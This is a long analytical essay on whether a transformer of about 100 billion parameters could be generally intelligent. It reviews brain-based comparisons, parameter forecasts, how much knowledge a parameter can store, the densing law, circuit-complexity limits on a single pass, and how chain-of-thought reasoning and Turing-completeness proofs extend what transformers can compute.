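In *From Dennett to Transformers*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Abela (2025) compares language models with the human brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between them. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain has about 570 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and 1,000 times as many as a model with 100 billion. Abela estimates that language models in general fall short of the brain by roughly two orders of magnitude.

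John Abela, a computer scientist at the University of Malta, thinks the brain's size matters. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and he argues that evolution would not have produced an organ that needs so much without large benefits. He also points out that human neurons are much like those of apes, and attributes the apes' lack of language to the size and complexity of their brains. He suggests that human intelligence may have very high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest program able to produce it would be very long. If the program were long enough, a small model could not contain it.

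The energy argument suggests that a large brain was useful to our ancestors, but it doesn't show how small a network could be and still have the same abilities. The argument from Kolmogorov complexity has a similar gap, because a large system can do a job that a much shorter program could also do. The human genome contains the inherited instructions for growing a brain that can learn, and its roughly 3 billion base pairs hold less than a gigabyte of information. Learning adds to that, so an adult mind may well need more than a gigabyte. But the number of synapses is a poor guide to how complicated the underlying design has to be.

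Abela calls the numerical comparison a heuristic. A synapse changes as the brain learns, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. If this makes a synapse more useful than a parameter, the real gap is larger than a factor of 570. But a transformer applies the same parameters to every token it reads, whereas the brain needs separate synapses for separate parts of the visual field and also has to control a body. These differences could make the gap much smaller. Nobody has measured how many parameters a synapse is equivalent to, and in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak sees no reason to expect equal ability per parameter in brains and artificial networks.

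In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the research funder Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the brain's computation rather than its synapses. Her *biological anchors* are estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative AI, each based on a different biological comparison. One estimates the compute needed to train a neural network that does about as many operations per second as the brain, or about 10¹⁵. Another is the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations, and a third is all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Training GPT-3 had already taken 3 × 10²³ operations, about a third of the childhood figure.

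The anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast depended heavily on the weight Cotra gave to each. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and this non-biological input has proved to be one of the least accurate in her forecast.

### Barak's forecast of 10 to 100 trillion

In 2022 Barak estimated that AGI, by which he meant a capable remote worker, would take 10 to 100 trillion parameters, or about 60 to 600 times as many as GPT-3 has. He assumed for the sake of argument that scale was enough.

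Barak relied partly on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests on which scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. The models of the time scored below 20 out of 100 on many of these tests. He thought that solving them all would take at least ten times the half-trillion parameters of Google's PaLM. An employee also has to remember last week's work and get through long exchanges without going wrong, and he expected these demands to increase the number of parameters needed.

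He doubted that anyone would build such a model soon because of the cost of training. If the training text grows in proportion to the parameters, the cost grows with the square of the model's size. Starting from $5 million for a GPT-3-class model, he estimated $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion.

Other guesses from the time were also in the trillions. In 2020, Gwern judged from the graphs that models would solve many benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked that the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2⁴².

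Barak's worry about memory is the easiest part of his forecast to check. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens. He warned that making this 100 times longer in a standard transformer would take 10,000 times as much computation, though he mentioned that researchers were working on more efficient designs. The gpt-oss-120b model takes in 131,072 tokens, 64 times as many as GPT-3, with fewer parameters. In half of its layers, attention covers only 128 tokens at a time, so the computation in those layers grows much more slowly with the length of the text.

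Barak's main figure, 10 to 100 trillion parameters, is harder to judge because the developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them from the number of obscure facts each model could recall. The estimates are 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5, though the true sizes could be about three times larger or smaller. If the estimates are roughly right, these models are still below Barak's range or only just inside it. This doesn't refute him, since he claimed only that this range might well be enough, and he expected a working system to need new ideas besides scale. But he and Gwern both extended trends in models built by similar methods, and the methods have since changed.

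### How much can a parameter store?

The number of parameters does limit how many facts a model can hold. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on controlled collections of facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), so they could calculate how much information each model had stored. The models could hold at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and they could still hold 2 bits after the researchers rounded each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

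Morris and colleagues (2025) arrived at a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in a study that separated memorised data from general patterns, as Bojie Li reports. For 100 billion parameters, the two figures give

100 billion × 2 bits = 200 billion bits = 25 gigabytes

100 billion × 3.6 bits = 360 billion bits = 45 gigabytes

GPT-3 could hold 44 to 79 gigabytes. Its 300 billion training tokens, at about four characters each, came to 1.2 trillion characters, or 1,200 gigabytes. That text would still take up about 105 gigabytes if it were compressed to 0.7 bits per character, the level of human prediction that Gwern cites. GPT-3 therefore could not have memorised all of it.

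In practice, models store less than these limits allow. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure assumes ideal training, but ordinary text rarely mentions most facts. Another team, whose work Bojie Li cites, estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

These figures don't apply directly to skills. A model can memorise sums one at a time or learn a procedure for addition. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space the procedure would take. But the procedure works for every sum, so a model trained on enough sums saves space by learning it. A model may therefore need far fewer parameters to reason well than to recall everything people might ask it about.

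### Same size, five years later

Several open-weight models from 2025 have about 100 billion parameters in total. Comparing them with some larger models from the same year helps to separate the effect of size from the effect of age. The table gives their scores on the MMLU exam, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Parameter counts are in billions and scores are percentages.

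| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 | 175 | 43.9 | – | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 2025 | 106 | 12 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 14.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 117 | 5.1 | 90.0 | 80.1 | – |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 | 32 | 90.0 | 79.1 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | 671 | 37 | 89.1 | – | 27.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,043 | 32 | 89.5 | – | 31.0 |

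Random guessing on MMLU earns 25 per cent. In 2020, GPT-3 answered fewer than half the questions correctly, while gpt-oss-120b, which has fewer parameters both in total and active per token, answered 90 per cent correctly. Even gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion parameters, scored 85.3 per cent. A lack of parameters therefore does not explain GPT-3's poor result.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 worked only from examples in the prompt, whereas developers trained later models to answer questions. MMLU has also been on the internet since 2020, so newer models may have seen some of its questions. Memorisation is less likely on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, on which gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5 per cent without tools. The competition took place in February 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff, which OpenAI gives as June 2024.

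Much of that mathematics score came from inference compute. Users can set gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which changes the length of its chain of thought. With the same parameters, its AIME score rose from 50.4 per cent at low effort to 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high. The effect was small on MMLU, where the model already scored 85.9 per cent at low effort. Most of its advantage over GPT-3 on that exam therefore came from better training rather than longer reasoning.

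A small model can also reason at length because each token takes little computation. The 21-billion-parameter version wrote more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on average. It uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, so this took about as much arithmetic as GPT-3 uses to write 400 tokens, not counting the extra arithmetic for attention over long texts.

The newer models are no larger than GPT-3, but their developers used more compute to train them. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as many as for GPT-3. GLM-4.5 trained on 23 trillion tokens, more than 70 times as many as GPT-3. The gains at a fixed size are therefore evidence against a limit near 100 billion parameters, but not against the importance of scale in general.

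A larger model still has an advantage when its developers use the same methods. GLM-4.5 has more than three times as many parameters as its sibling GLM-4.5-Air, and it did better on most tests that *GLM-4.5* reports for both. It scored 52.8 per cent to the smaller model's 42.5 on a test of long conversations, and 37.5 to 30.0 on command-line tasks. The smaller model did slightly better on following instructions and on simulated airline bookings. These differences are small compared with the 43 points between GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-3 on MMLU.

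### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, tracks such comparisons over time. It measures a model's capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 10 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 30 billion has a density of 3. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the group's fit to 29 open-weight models shows the highest density doubling about every 3.3 months. Bojie Li gives the doubling period as 3.5 months.

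This rate is hard to believe over longer periods. Doubling every 3.5 months multiplies density by about 11 in one year and by more than 1,200 in three. Yet Bojie Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold gain in three years, or one doubling every 11 months. The example may understate progress, because MMLU scores cannot rise much above 90 per cent, but the gain is less than a hundredth of what doubling every 3.5 months would produce.

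The Tsinghua group acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability, so they estimate relative density from widely used benchmarks. Training a small model on material that closely resembles those benchmarks raises its measured density more than its general ability. The law is therefore better evidence that small models are improving quickly than of their exact rate of improvement.

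Benchmark scores rise over time among models of equal size. Bojie Li compared published results for open-weight models and separated the effect of size from that of release date. At a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA and 0.6 on MMLU. On SimpleQA, they rose by only 0.03 points a month.

### Facts are harder to compress

Bojie Li argues that developers can find more compact ways for a model to reason, but the model cannot work out an arbitrary fact that it hasn't stored. Someone who knows only that a club was founded in one of 500 possible years still needs about 9 bits of information to name the year, however well they reason.

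To test this, he wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity. Many were about when a museum, bridge or sports club was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist worked on. He tested 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, to relate scores to size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. In mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters, as one would expect if the facts are spread across all the experts.

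Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge per parameter grew as fast as the densing law predicts, scores at a fixed size should have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month between September 2023 and June 2026. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Letting a model reason before it answered added 2.3 points on average but nothing on the most obscure questions.

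Some of this pattern comes from how he chose the questions. He sorted them using six reference models of increasing size and dropped about 15 per cent because a smaller model had succeeded where a larger one failed. The remaining questions therefore favour larger models. He also counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. His estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which he attributes to more frequent refusals.

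SimpleQA avoids the selection problem because others wrote its questions, but he had only ten models with comparable scores on it. In the table above, SimpleQA scores rise with total size, from 14.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air to 31.0 for Kimi K2, while MMLU scores barely change. *GLM-4.5* also lists one exception, Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters and scores 45.8 per cent on SimpleQA, well above Kimi K2, which has more than four times as many parameters. Size limits how much knowledge a model can hold, but the choice of training data affects how much of that capacity goes to the facts on a particular test.

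Scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, also suggest slow progress on facts. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 answered 71.2 per cent of the questions correctly with examples in its prompt. Kimi K2, which has six times as many total parameters, scored 85.1 per cent before any training to follow instructions. The gain was 14 points, compared with 46 points on MMLU.

### What could a size threshold mean?

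Strictly, the claim that 100 billion parameters are too few means that no data, training method or amount of inference compute could make a model of that size generally intelligent. To prove this, a critic would have to find something that every AGI must store in its parameters and that doesn't fit into 25 to 45 gigabytes. Obscure facts take up a lot of space, but they are a weak candidate because a well-educated adult, the standard in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, doesn't know when most bridges opened either. People look such facts up, and OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to search the web for the same purpose.

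Stored knowledge is still valuable. A doctor has to know that a rare disease exists before thinking to look it up, and a scientist can notice a connection between two fields only after learning something about both. A small model that depends on searching may miss such connections. How much an AGI must know depends on how AGI is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would require expert knowledge in many fields, far more than one adult has.

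A weaker claim, that 100 billion parameters are too few *with present methods*, may be true. No model of that size meets a demanding definition of AGI, and larger models in the same family usually do better. But the number of parameters needed falls whenever developers find better data or training methods, or let the model reason for longer. In 2020 a model with 175 billion parameters could not pass MMLU, and within five years one with 21 billion did.

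Adding parameters also cannot fix some weaknesses, such as the lack of long-term memory storage that Hendrycks and colleagues found. A larger model can store more of what it learns in training, but if its parameters stay fixed afterwards, even 10 trillion of them will not record what a user told it yesterday.

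## What can a transformer of fixed size compute?

Premise 2 of the argument against 100-billion-parameter transformers is that transformers of any size compute too little for general intelligence. Computer scientists have proved several relevant theorems, and the results depend heavily on whether the model has to answer at once or can write intermediate steps first.

### One pass through the layers

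GPT-3 sends every token through 96 layers, whether the prompt is a trivial question or a request for a long proof. A longer input adds work to each layer, but the layer processes all the tokens at the same time. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations a single pass can do in sequence, with each depending on the result of the one before.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. The paper used threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. (AND, OR and NOT are special cases.) Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for all input lengths takes a family of circuits, one for each length.

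TC⁰ is the class of problems that such a family can solve when the depth stays constant as the input length n grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in constant time. They include multiplying and dividing long numbers and adding up a long list of them, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*.

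The theorem is that a single pass of a *log-precision* transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. Log precision means the numbers inside the model have at most c × log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. For GPT-3's maximum input of 2,048 tokens, log n is 11, so c = 3 allows 33 bits, while real models typically use 16 or 32. A number with this many bits can identify any position in the input but can't store the whole input.

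The proof converts the transformer into a circuit one layer at a time:

- Most operations in a layer use data from only one or two tokens, which amounts to some multiple of log n bits. That many bits can take only n^c different values, for some constant c. A circuit can therefore hold a complete lookup table for the operation, with a depth of 3.
- Only the sums in attention combine data from all n tokens. A threshold circuit can add n numbers at some constant depth D.
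- Each layer uses three lookup tables and two sums in succession, so its circuit has depth 9 + 2D. With another table at the start, a model with d layers has depth 3 + (9 + 2D)d.

For GPT-3, this comes to 867 + 192D. Input length does not appear in the formula, so the depth is constant. The depth doesn't depend on the parameter values either, so no amount of training could take a single pass outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one simple program can generate the circuits for all input lengths. If no such program were required, a family of circuits could have the answers to unsolvable problems built in.

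The result does not depend much on the exact precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond what anyone would use. Li and colleagues place a single pass in an even smaller class when the model uses a fixed number of bits and rounds after every addition, so such a pass cannot determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. They leave open one realistic case, in which the model uses log-precision floating-point numbers and rounds after every addition.

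Showing that a transformer cannot solve a *particular* problem also requires proving that the problem lies outside TC⁰. Nobody has proved this for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The usual examples rely on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates have two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. Most experts believe this conjecture.

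The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a practical transformer may easily solve the same problems on short inputs, and their theorem does not give the length at which a particular model must fail.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the one in position 1. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The ball moves to position 3 and then to position 5, where it stays. A person could follow a thousand swaps by remembering only the ball's current position. A transformer that answers in one pass receives all thousand swaps together and must combine them within its fixed number of layers.

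Counting the swaps isn't enough to locate the ball, because their order matters. If the ball starts in position 1 and the cups in positions 3 and 5 are swapped before those in 1 and 3, it ends up in position 3 instead of 5. A light switch is much easier to follow, because whether the light is on after a thousand instructions depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. A TC⁰ circuit can work that out by counting the flips.

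David Barrington proved in 1989 that combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His proof uses an algebraic property that rearrangements of four or fewer objects lack, which is why the example needs five cups. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, every transformer has a number of swaps beyond which a single pass will sometimes give the wrong answer.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that several ordinary tasks contain the cup problem. They include working out a chess position from a list of moves that gives only the starting and finishing squares, following the variables in a Python program, and keeping track of who has which coin in a story. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), any other state-tracking task in this family can be converted into one about rearranging five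 or more objects.

Replacing the transformer does not necessarily help. Merrill and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to S4, which de Freitas had offered as an example of the research that scaling needed, and to its successor Mamba. In their experiments, a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a running record, learned to combine rearrangements with a single layer. Transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn to do so with a fixed number of layers.

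Recurrent networks became less popular than transformers partly because they cannot process a whole training text in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture parallel enough for training at massive scale will have limits like the transformer's, and that this may be an inherent weakness of scaling. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. The later paper on state-space models gives some reason to doubt it. Merrill and colleagues let each input token affect how the model updates its state, which enabled a one-layer model to solve the cup problem while keeping most of the parallelism. It was still unknown whether this would work in a large language model.

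### Why depth helps more than width

The cup problem can be solved with fewer layers than there are swaps. Combining eight swaps in pairs gives four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and a million take twenty.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this method to prove that a transformer can follow n rearrangements in one pass if it has

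4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. The same is true of any problem that a finite automaton can solve, that is, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once. Twenty-two rounds need 93 layers, so GPT-3's 96 would be enough for 2²², or about 4 million, swaps, far more than its input could hold. The proof idealises attention slightly, by having each attention head divide its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens and ignore the rest. With that proviso, a model as deep as GPT-3 could have parameters that solve every cup problem short enough for it to read.

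The formula guarantees fewer swaps for shallower models, 64 with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. Merrill and Sabharwal give somewhat higher figures, 107 and about 440,000, because they don't round the logarithm up.

Making a model wider at the same depth has much less effect. TC⁰ already allows the number of gates to grow as any fixed power of n, so a wider model still fits inside it, even if its width grows in the same way. To test this, Merrill and Sabharwal trained small transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements, up to 1,024 steps long, and measured how far each model got with at least 95 per cent accuracy. For a width of 512, the number of layers needed was about

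4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

Doubling the length of the sequence therefore took about five more layers. For models with six layers and width w, the length they could handle was about

n = 7.2 × log₂ w − 41.7

so doubling the width, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, added only about seven steps.

These fits imply that a deep, narrow model needs far fewer parameters to follow 100 rearrangements than a shallow, wide one. A model of width 512 needs about 16 layers, or 50 million parameters by the formula 12 × layers × width². A six-layer model would need a width of about 840,000, or some 50 trillion parameters. The six-layer estimate extrapolates far beyond the widest model in the experiment, which had a width of 1,024, so only its order of magnitude is of interest. Still, the comparison shows that parameter count is a poor guide to this ability. Loss is also a poor guide, because Kaplan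 and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affects it.

A model can also gain depth without adding parameters by repeating the same block of layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs. If its depth grows as log n, such a model can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, another problem that a fixed-depth transformer probably can't solve. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points. However, their construction also adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, or about 2 million for 128 points. Even then, the model probably can't solve some other problems, such as systems of linear equations.

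### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, was for a time the best-known experimental evidence that transformers could not carry out long calculations. It tested language models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and very few when the numbers were longer. Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplication problems, but it did well only on problems of the sizes it had been trained on and failed on larger ones. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen in training, and that errors built up from one step to the next.

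*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) cites another finding from the study of GPT-4's multiplication, that GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of dependent steps. We would expect this if the number of layers were the obstacle, but depth alone cannot explain why GPT-4 failed to multiply. Multiplication is in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything in TC⁰ if it is wide enough and can have different parameters for each input length. Suitable parameters therefore exist for some transformer of constant depth, but training had not found them.

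Models that reason before answering can now carry out far longer calculations, as Sinha and colleagues showed with their running-total test. A model whose harness lets it run code can also multiply numbers on an ordinary processor, which will get the right answer regardless of what the model has learned about arithmetic.

### Writing down the steps

In a chain of thought, each new token becomes part of the input to the next run, so the first layer can use a result that took all 96 layers to compute. With T intermediate tokens, the model can do about T calculations in succession, and T can grow with the problem while the number of layers stays fixed.

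This makes the cup problem easy. After each swap, the model writes the ball's current position, which it can work out from the swap and the last position it wrote. There are 5 positions and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 50 entries covers every case. For the three swaps in the example, the model writes 3, 5 and 5. A thousand swaps take a thousand short steps, each needing only a few layers.

How much a model can compute depends on how many steps it may take for an input of length n:

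| Intermediate steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite automaton can, including the cup problem at any length |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |

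A logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps adds nothing to what a transformer can compute. If each step is a single bit, log n steps allow only n different chains, so a circuit can try them all in parallel and pick the one in which every step follows from the previous one. Li and colleagues used this argument to tighten an earlier bound by Merrill and Sabharwal.

The linear and polynomial results come from Merrill and Sabharwal. They proved that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t intermediate tokens, under some technical assumptions about attention and how the model rescales its numbers between layers. An ordinary computer can in turn simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the prompt. With a polynomial number of intermediate tokens, a transformer can therefore solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can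 solve in polynomial time. They add that running a large model a polynomial number of times would probably be impractical, since even n² tokens would be 100 million for a 10,000-token prompt.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result using circuits. Their transformer simulates a circuit with T gates in T steps. At each step, attention fetches the values of a gate's two inputs, the small network in the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as the next token. The numbers that mark each token's position store the description of the circuit. Their theorem allows different parameters for each input length, so we can learn less from it than from Merrill and Sabharwal's about what a single trained model could do.

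Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With intermediate steps, the models solved the task. Training on worked steps gives a model more information as well as more computation. To separate the two, the researchers also trained some models to predict the intermediate results without letting them read those results back before answering. Only the models that could read their own steps did well.

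Extra tokens have to carry information to be useful in this way. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, models that wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning did no better than models that answered directly. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel, but they could not pass a result from one run to the next.

### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. If transformers are Turing-complete, they can carry out any ordinary algorithm, so premise 2 cannot be justified by claiming that some such algorithm is beyond them. Several teams have proved that transformers are Turing-complete, but under different assumptions.

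Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, published the first proof of Turing completeness that did not attach an external memory to the model. In a proof of this kind, the model writes one token for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To read the tape, the model adds up the past moves to find the current position, then uses attention to retrieve the last symbol written there. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Position numbers can grow as the computation continues, so the model needs more and more bits to represent them, but real models have a fixed number of bits.

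In the earlier proofs, each task could have its own transformer, whereas people use one language model for many tasks and change only the prompt. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program made of simple instructions, such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump to another instruction if this cell contains 0", and the model executes it in its chain of thought. A computation of t steps takes at most about t × log t tokens. This proof also assumes exact arithmetic, and the precision it needs grows with the length of the computation.

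In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) removed the need for growing precision. The number of parameters and the number of bits in each one stay fixed, and only the context window, the text that the model can read at once, has to grow. They treat the window as a queue. At each step the model reads the oldest token, which then drops out of the window, and adds a new one at the other end. The model can simulate a Turing machine by cycling the contents of the machine's tape through this queue.

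Li and Wang also showed that a transformer of constant size with a window of s tokens can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with an amount of memory proportional to s. Earlier proofs had suggested that the window must grow with the running time, which can be far larger than the memory. The simulation is slow, since a computation with t steps and s cells of memory may take about t × s tokens. A program with a million steps and a thousand cells would take around a billion tokens, or nearly four months at 100 tokens a second.

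All three of these proofs use transformer parameters chosen by hand. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans et al., 2024) instead uses an existing model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without changing its parameters. The paper first shows that 2,027 simple rewriting rules are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. It then gives a prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly. A simple outer loop lets the model process texts longer than its window by moving the window along and adding each new token to the end of the text. Because the model only has to apply these 2,027 rules, testing each rule once was enough to establish the result for computations of any length.

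A Turing machine has unlimited memory, but no real model does. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its window could hold about 10^9,600 different texts. If it always picked the most probable token and kept only the latest 2,048, it would eventually return to a text it had already produced and repeat itself forever. GPT-3 is therefore strictly a finite automaton. A laptop is too, because its memory is also finite, but it can still run interesting programs. The practical limits are the amount of memory and the time available. Files that the model can read and write extend its memory beyond its window, as a disk extends a laptop's.

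Recent theory has moved towards more realistic models. A survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), still places essentially all known results for a single pass inside TC⁰, and also covers work on the minimum number of intermediate steps that particular algorithms need. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses low-precision arithmetic and softmax, the smooth form of attention that real models use. Most of the proofs use an all-or-nothing form instead.

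### What training finds

A proof that suitable parameters exist does not give a way to find them. Training may settle on a shortcut that works for inputs like those in the training data but fails on longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments on depth are encouraging, because trained models needed only 4.8 more layers per doubling of input length, compared with 4 in the best construction they had found. However, they trained those models only on this task and graded them on every intermediate result. For multiplication in 2023, the gap between what transformers could compute in principle and what they learned was much larger.

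Theorists have not settled which formal account best predicts what transformers learn. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) compares rival theories on the same tasks. It measures how many examples a model needs, whether it can handle inputs longer than those it was trained on, and how well the theories account for the performance of pretrained models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, is the best-known test of reasoning models on long step-by-step problems. It used four puzzles whose difficulty could be increased gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain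 difficulty both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

Critics objected to the design because some answers were too long for the models to write. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for 15. At about ten tokens per move, a full list for 15 discs would be over 300,000 tokens long. Alex Lawsen made this point in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution. When he asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one.

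Lawsen's objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but the models also generally failed at about 1,023 moves, a list that fits easily within their output limits. Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a different test, since solutions are common in programming textbooks. Much of the collapse could still come from compounding errors. Even a model that got 99.9 per cent of moves right would complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. The puzzles show that the models of early 2025 could not execute a long procedure reliably, but they are not evidence of a limit on the architecture, because a transformer with the right parameters could follow the same procedure for as long as its memory lasted.

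### Is emulation too slow?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the brain and AI, gave a different reason for doubting that Turing-completeness matters. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, written soon after GPT-3 appeared, he accepted that a neural network can in principle emulate any algorithm, but argued that it may do so far too slowly to be useful.

Byrnes's example was Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible moves in a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero uses it because engineers programmed it in, so the network did not have to discover it in training. Suppose a general-purpose recurrent network did learn the method. The chips would run a highly parallel calculation to imitate a machine that works one step at a time, and that imitated machine would carry out tree search, which is itself highly parallel. Byrnes guessed that this might be a million times less efficient than running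 a proper tree-search program on the same chips. If general intelligence requires an algorithm that fits neural networks equally badly, no network of affordable size will solve the problem.

He thought he knew of such an algorithm. In his view, the brain understands things by searching an enormous number of possible explanations until it finds one that fits. Someone who stares at a picture long enough may suddenly recognise a camouflaged animal, because the search has had time to reach the right explanation. Byrnes suggested that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this process, but that its fixed number of layers would cut the search short, so that a transformer that reproduced the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search could never go further, however much time the problem required. He added that Sutton's bitter lesson did not answer this objection, because it does not imply that every general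 method will succeed.

Byrnes was very unsure of all this and almost deleted the essay before posting it. After Gwern and others commented, he narrowed his claim from neural networks in general to particular architectures. He now argued that any given architecture will be unable to do some kinds of processing without an enormous slowdown. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with all or even most of the essay.

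With chain of thought, a model can write down its steps and read them back, so it can extend a search for as long as its memory and budget allow, and its 96 layers no longer determine when it has to stop. But emulation can take even more computation than Byrnes guessed. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for every token. If each token recorded one step of a Turing machine, GPT-3 would use 350 billion operations per step, and gpt-oss-120b, which has far fewer active parameters, would use about 10 billion. An ordinary processor needs only a handful.

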